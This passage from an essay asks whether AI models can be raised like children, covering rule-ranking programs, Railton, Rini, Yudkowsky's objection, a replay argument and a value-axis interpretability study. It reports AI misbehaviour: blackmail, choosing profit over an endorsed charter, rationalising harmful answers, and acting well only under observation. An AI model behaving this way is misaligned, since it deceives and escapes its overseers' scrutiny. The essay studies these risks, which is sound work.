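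They report no experiments. Later evidence on fixed texts is mixed. Stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, but models that had read the shipping charter kept endorsing it while choosing profit. A model that learns to predict a narrator who agrees with his grandfather may learn only how such narrators talk.

*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) adds that model raising gives no way to check which values the model has picked up. It proposes a separate program that ranks possible actions by explicit rules. If an attacker asks where someone is hiding, telling the truth breaks the rule that protects life (priority 100), and lying breaks the rule of truthfulness (priority 50). The program starts at the highest priority and stops at the first level where the two actions differ, so it ranks the lie higher without a specific exception for lying to attackers. If two actions tie at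 every level, the program reports that its rules don't decide between them, and a teacher can then review the case and add a rule or a training example.

That last step is adaptive feedback, and it applies only where the rules don't settle the case. But the program depends on another system to recognise lies and manipulation, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that an error there would go unnoticed. Because the program checks only proposed actions, a model could also pass without valuing the rules.

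Railton gives social partners a larger role. An infant who trusted no one without proof of their reliability would miss the experiences that could provide that proof. Infants therefore start by trusting and cooperating, and become choosier about whom they trust and cooperate with as they learn. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task that has gone wrong, even without reward or encouragement. Railton suggests that machines that start with curiosity and a similar provisional trust could learn ethics by working alongside people.

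Much of this learning would still come from watching. Railton polled students about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. Most said they should not beckon a man onto the track to stop the trolley with his body. Most also said they should wave the five workers aside, even though another man will follow the same gesture onto the track and die. The students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton concludes that people judge such acts partly by asking what sort of person would do them, drawing on years of experience of other people. The classroom polls were informal, as Railton says, but if the explanation is right, a model could get much of the necessary experience from reading about people.

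Railton also hopes that ethical sensitivity will be hard to remove from an intelligent machine, because it grows out of the same abilities as the rest of its intelligence. Language models offer little support for this so far, because fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model behave badly across many subjects even as it gets better at that task.

In *Raising good robots* (2017), the philosopher Regina Rini treats argument as the important part of parenting. A child acts, the parent objects and explains, and over many rounds the child learns to reflect on her beliefs and defend them. Rini thinks we should treat intelligent machines the same way and accept that their morality will gradually diverge from ours. She thinks we should try to persuade them, and step in only when they risk obvious, immediate harm. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment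 Problem* (2026) similarly proposes that humans guide the AI strongly at first, gradually hand it authority in limited areas, and negotiate a constitution with it.

Rini requires only that the machine can give reasons we find intelligible, even if we disagree with them. This is a weak safeguard against language models, which are very good at producing reasons. The models that learned to answer harmful requests nearly always generated arguments that their rules did not apply before answering.

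Rini also describes a machine that learned from live conversation with whoever turned up. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within hours users had taught it to praise photos of Hitler. Tay had plenty of responsive partners but lacked good ones.

Good parents use rewards sparingly. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, recounts how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found her forcing water into the boy to earn more. Christian notes that parents use such incentives as a short-term tactic within a relationship that rests on something else. In reinforcement learning, there is no relationship beyond the incentive. If that broader relationship is what models are missing, more responsive rewards would not supply it.

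### Levers and machinery

The best-known objection to all these proposals comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In his story, a spaceship captain boards an alien ship that can pass through solid rock, finds the lever that makes it do so, and takes the lever home to fit to his own ship, leaving behind all the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks people who want to give an AI loving parents make the same mistake. Kindness helps make children kind because evolution built brains that respond to kindness that way, and a computer program has no such brain.

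The second step of the argument is that responding to conditions takes more machinery than doing the same thing regardless. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. By the same reasoning, a program that becomes kind when its parents are kind is harder to build than one that is kind anyway, so anyone who could build the first should build the second. A program whose only goal is paperclips would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

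Developmental research supports the claim about children. Christian describes experiments by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-olds went to help an adult whose hands were too full to open a door. Christian regards this urge as more or less hardwired. A parent who praises a helpful toddler is encouraging a motive the child already has. Railton implicitly concedes part of the point, since the machines in his proposal have to start with curiosity and trust, which somebody has to put there.

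The economist Robin Hanson replied that a grown AI will still depend on the environment in which it grew up. Yudkowsky agreed, but added that the AI's designers determine how it depends on that environment. Both are right, and their exchange leaves open what effect a kind environment has under today's training methods.

Ben Goertzel, who was developing the AI system OpenCog, defended upbringing on different grounds. *The challenges of bringing up AIs* (2012) begins with the worry that a well-behaved young AI might have learned to be friendly, to lie, or to behave only during tests. It might also have the wrong idea of what counts as a human or as suffering, because some things seemed too obvious to teach. Goertzel answered that his confidence came from knowing how OpenCog works, not from mistaking it for a child. OpenCog stores its goals as labelled items, so its designers could look up which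 situations and actions it connects with each goal and check that it was not learning to deceive them.

That is a reasonable answer for a system with readable goals, but Goertzel admitted that the connections would be hard to interpret in a complex version, and he had not yet worked out the argument in detail. A neural network has no labelled goals, so this defence is much weaker for current models.

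Another participant argued that even small differences in the brain produce sociopaths, whom nobody can reliably bring up to share our values. But a mother's responsiveness may matter most for children who feel little guilt. Differences in how a learner is built may change which parts of an upbringing work without making upbringing useless.

Another reply became possible only with language models. Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing each emotional response by hand, which nobody does now. Human writing contains countless examples of people returning kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred. A model has to learn these patterns to predict the text well, so pretraining may give it something that works like the missing emotional machinery.

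The experiments on cheating give this reply some support, because permission to cheat changed what models learned from the same rewards. Similarly, a boy who takes biscuits with his mother's permission learns something different from a boy who steals them.

How far the resemblance goes is unclear. A model that has only learned to predict text will write "I'm hungry" because a person would write it there, not because it needs anything. Its grateful replies to a kind teacher might likewise be accurate predictions that don't affect how it acts once the teacher is gone. A model also learns resentment and revenge from human text. If it responds to good treatment because people do, it may also respond to bad treatment the way people do, and developers would then have more to worry about than a shortage of responsive feedback.

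### The argument from replay

The comparison with deprived children holds only if the absence of a partner can itself do harm. There is a fairly direct argument that this absence alone can't harm a language model.

Write *w* for all of a model's internal settings and *d* for the data it receives at one step of training. The next settings are

*w*′ = *w* + η*g*(*w*, *d*)

where *g* is the direction of the correction and η is its size. Nothing in the formula records where *d* came from. If two models start with the same settings and receive the same data in the same order, they have the same settings after one step, therefore after two, and so on to the end. It makes no difference that one of them was in a live exchange and the other was reading the transcript. The replay of an online preference run came out almost exactly this way. Lack of contingency therefore can't harm a model directly.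 It can do harm only by giving the model data that don't suit its current state.

Suppose a learner's skill is a single number, each lesson moves it halfway to a target, and a live teacher always sets the target one point above the learner's present level. With this teacher, a learner who starts at 0 gets targets of 1, 1.5 and 2, and finishes at 1.5. A second learner who starts at 0 and gets the same targets from a file also finishes at 1.5, but would finish at about 1.1 if the file listed them in reverse order. A learner who starts at 2 gets worse on the original file, finishing at 1.75, whereas a live teacher would have brought that learner to 3.5.

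The perfect script exists only because a live teacher once produced it, and it is perfect only for an identical learner. The argument therefore doesn't make responsive teachers unnecessary. It identifies what they contribute, which is the choice of the next example. Anything else that can choose equally good examples will do as well, including a developer who studies the model's errors and writes a new file. (The argument also concerns only what the model becomes. It has no bearing on whether a model could find its training unpleasant.)

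### Why a recording upsets a baby

Infants seem to be a counterexample, since in some studies they become upset when a recording of their mother replaces the live video link. *Neonates' responses to repeated exposure to a still face* reports that infants of 6 to 12 weeks happily re-engage with their mothers when live play resumes. Tiredness would not lift just as live play resumed, so this strengthens the case that the infants had noticed the difference.

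But the baby does not receive the same data twice, because she learns from the combination of what she does and what follows, and she keeps moving and babbling during the recording. Her mother's smile, which came just after she cooed on the live link, now comes while she is looking at her foot. If she repeated every movement at exactly the right moment, she could not tell the recording from the live link.

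The replay argument is therefore also true of infants, but it has little practical use because nobody can hold an infant's side of the exchange fixed. In the language model experiment, the second model wrote nothing during training, so the replies could not mismatch its behaviour.

Infants may also be equipped to look for the mismatch. *Self or (M)other?* mentions a common view that they prefer responses that closely but imperfectly match their own behaviour, because a perfect match comes from their own body or a mirror, while a near match suggests another person. An infant who finds no match may lose interest or become distressed, and she will then learn less from what follows. Missing contingency could therefore do harm in a second way, but only to a learner that notices it is missing.

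### Does a model notice how things are going?

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found in *The Value Axis* that a language model tracks a related quantity, its expected chance of success. This is "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which has nothing to do with ethics.

The researchers used 300 conversations of a guessing game. A player rewrites a paragraph to meet a hidden requirement, such as including a dash, and receives only "+1" or "-1" as feedback. After some failures, the player works out the requirement and gets every later paragraph right on the first try. The researchers gave these conversations to Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and recorded its internal activity as it read the first paragraph after the discovery. They subtracted the average activity before the player met the requirement from the average activity after it, and called the resulting direction the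 value axis.

The axis also worked for 25 requirements that were not used to build it. Given one word from before the crucial point and one from after, it would rank them correctly more than 95% of the time. On competition mathematics problems, activity along the axis was higher when the model was confident of its answer, and it dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Activity was usually higher for correct computer code than for the same code with a bug.

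Jiang and colleagues then changed the activity directly. When they pushed it towards high value, the model backtracked less, expressed more confidence and wrote fewer comments in its code. Pushing it towards low value made the model express self-doubt and ramble. The axis therefore seems to both reflect how well the model is doing and help determine whether it persists.

Fixed examples could shift this sense of success. After supervised fine-tuning on science or mathematics questions, the model showed higher value on new answers of the same kind, but not on a separate mathematics test. Another experiment used DPO to make 50 copies of the model each prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit". The preferred word had the highest value among the options 21% of the time before training and 36% afterwards. The copies also wrote fewer comments in their code when they had to use their preferred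 word in variable names. Training that rewards one habit can apparently make a model more confident about unrelated work, which may not be desirable.

None of this shows that the model can detect contingency, because Qwen did not play the guessing game. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns, following a plan that fixed when the discovery would happen, and Qwen read them as though they were its own. The replies were therefore not responses to anything Qwen had done. The value axis still appeared, so a scripted conversation is enough to produce the model's sense that things are going well.

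The feedback in these scripts at least matched the attempts. A better test would let the model play for itself and, in half the games, replace its marks with marks from another game. If its internal activity distinguished real marks from substituted ones before it had said anything about them, it would have something like an infant's ability to detect contingency. Researchers would still have to test whether the substituted marks made it learn less. Jiang and colleagues studied mainly one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

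### What would follow for training?

If the comparison held in full, developers would have to change almost everything. Models would need live partners from early in pretraining, before some critical period ended, and no amount of rewritten text would make up for their absence. Aydin and colleagues' scripted grandfather would be no better than the recorded Mandarin lessons. Providing live partners would take enormous effort, but less than it first appears. In 2017, researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two clips of its latest attempts and asking which was better. Christian reports that a few hundred choices over about an hour were enough. Honesty would take much longer to teach, since nobody can recognise it in a short clip, but developers can copy a finished model, so they would have to train each new model this way only once.

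The evidence better supports a partial comparison with deprivation. A fixed dataset doesn't respond to what a model does or let the model influence what it sees next. Both limits can matter, because a model that has changed may need different examples. Developers can keep the data suited to the model by letting it act, looking at where it goes wrong, and replacing examples before they become outdated. Someone also has to look for situations the data leave out. Neither task requires a constant companion, and a warm companion who rewarded flattery would make things worse.

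The comparison may also fail altogether, and models may resemble deprived children only in the way we describe them. In that case, developers should choose training data entirely by what it teaches and how well the lesson lasts. They should also be careful with the language of upbringing. People who have watched a child behave well for years have good reason to trust her, because they know roughly what kind of mind she has. The same record from a model is weaker evidence, since it could equally come from a model that has learned to tell when its developers are watching.
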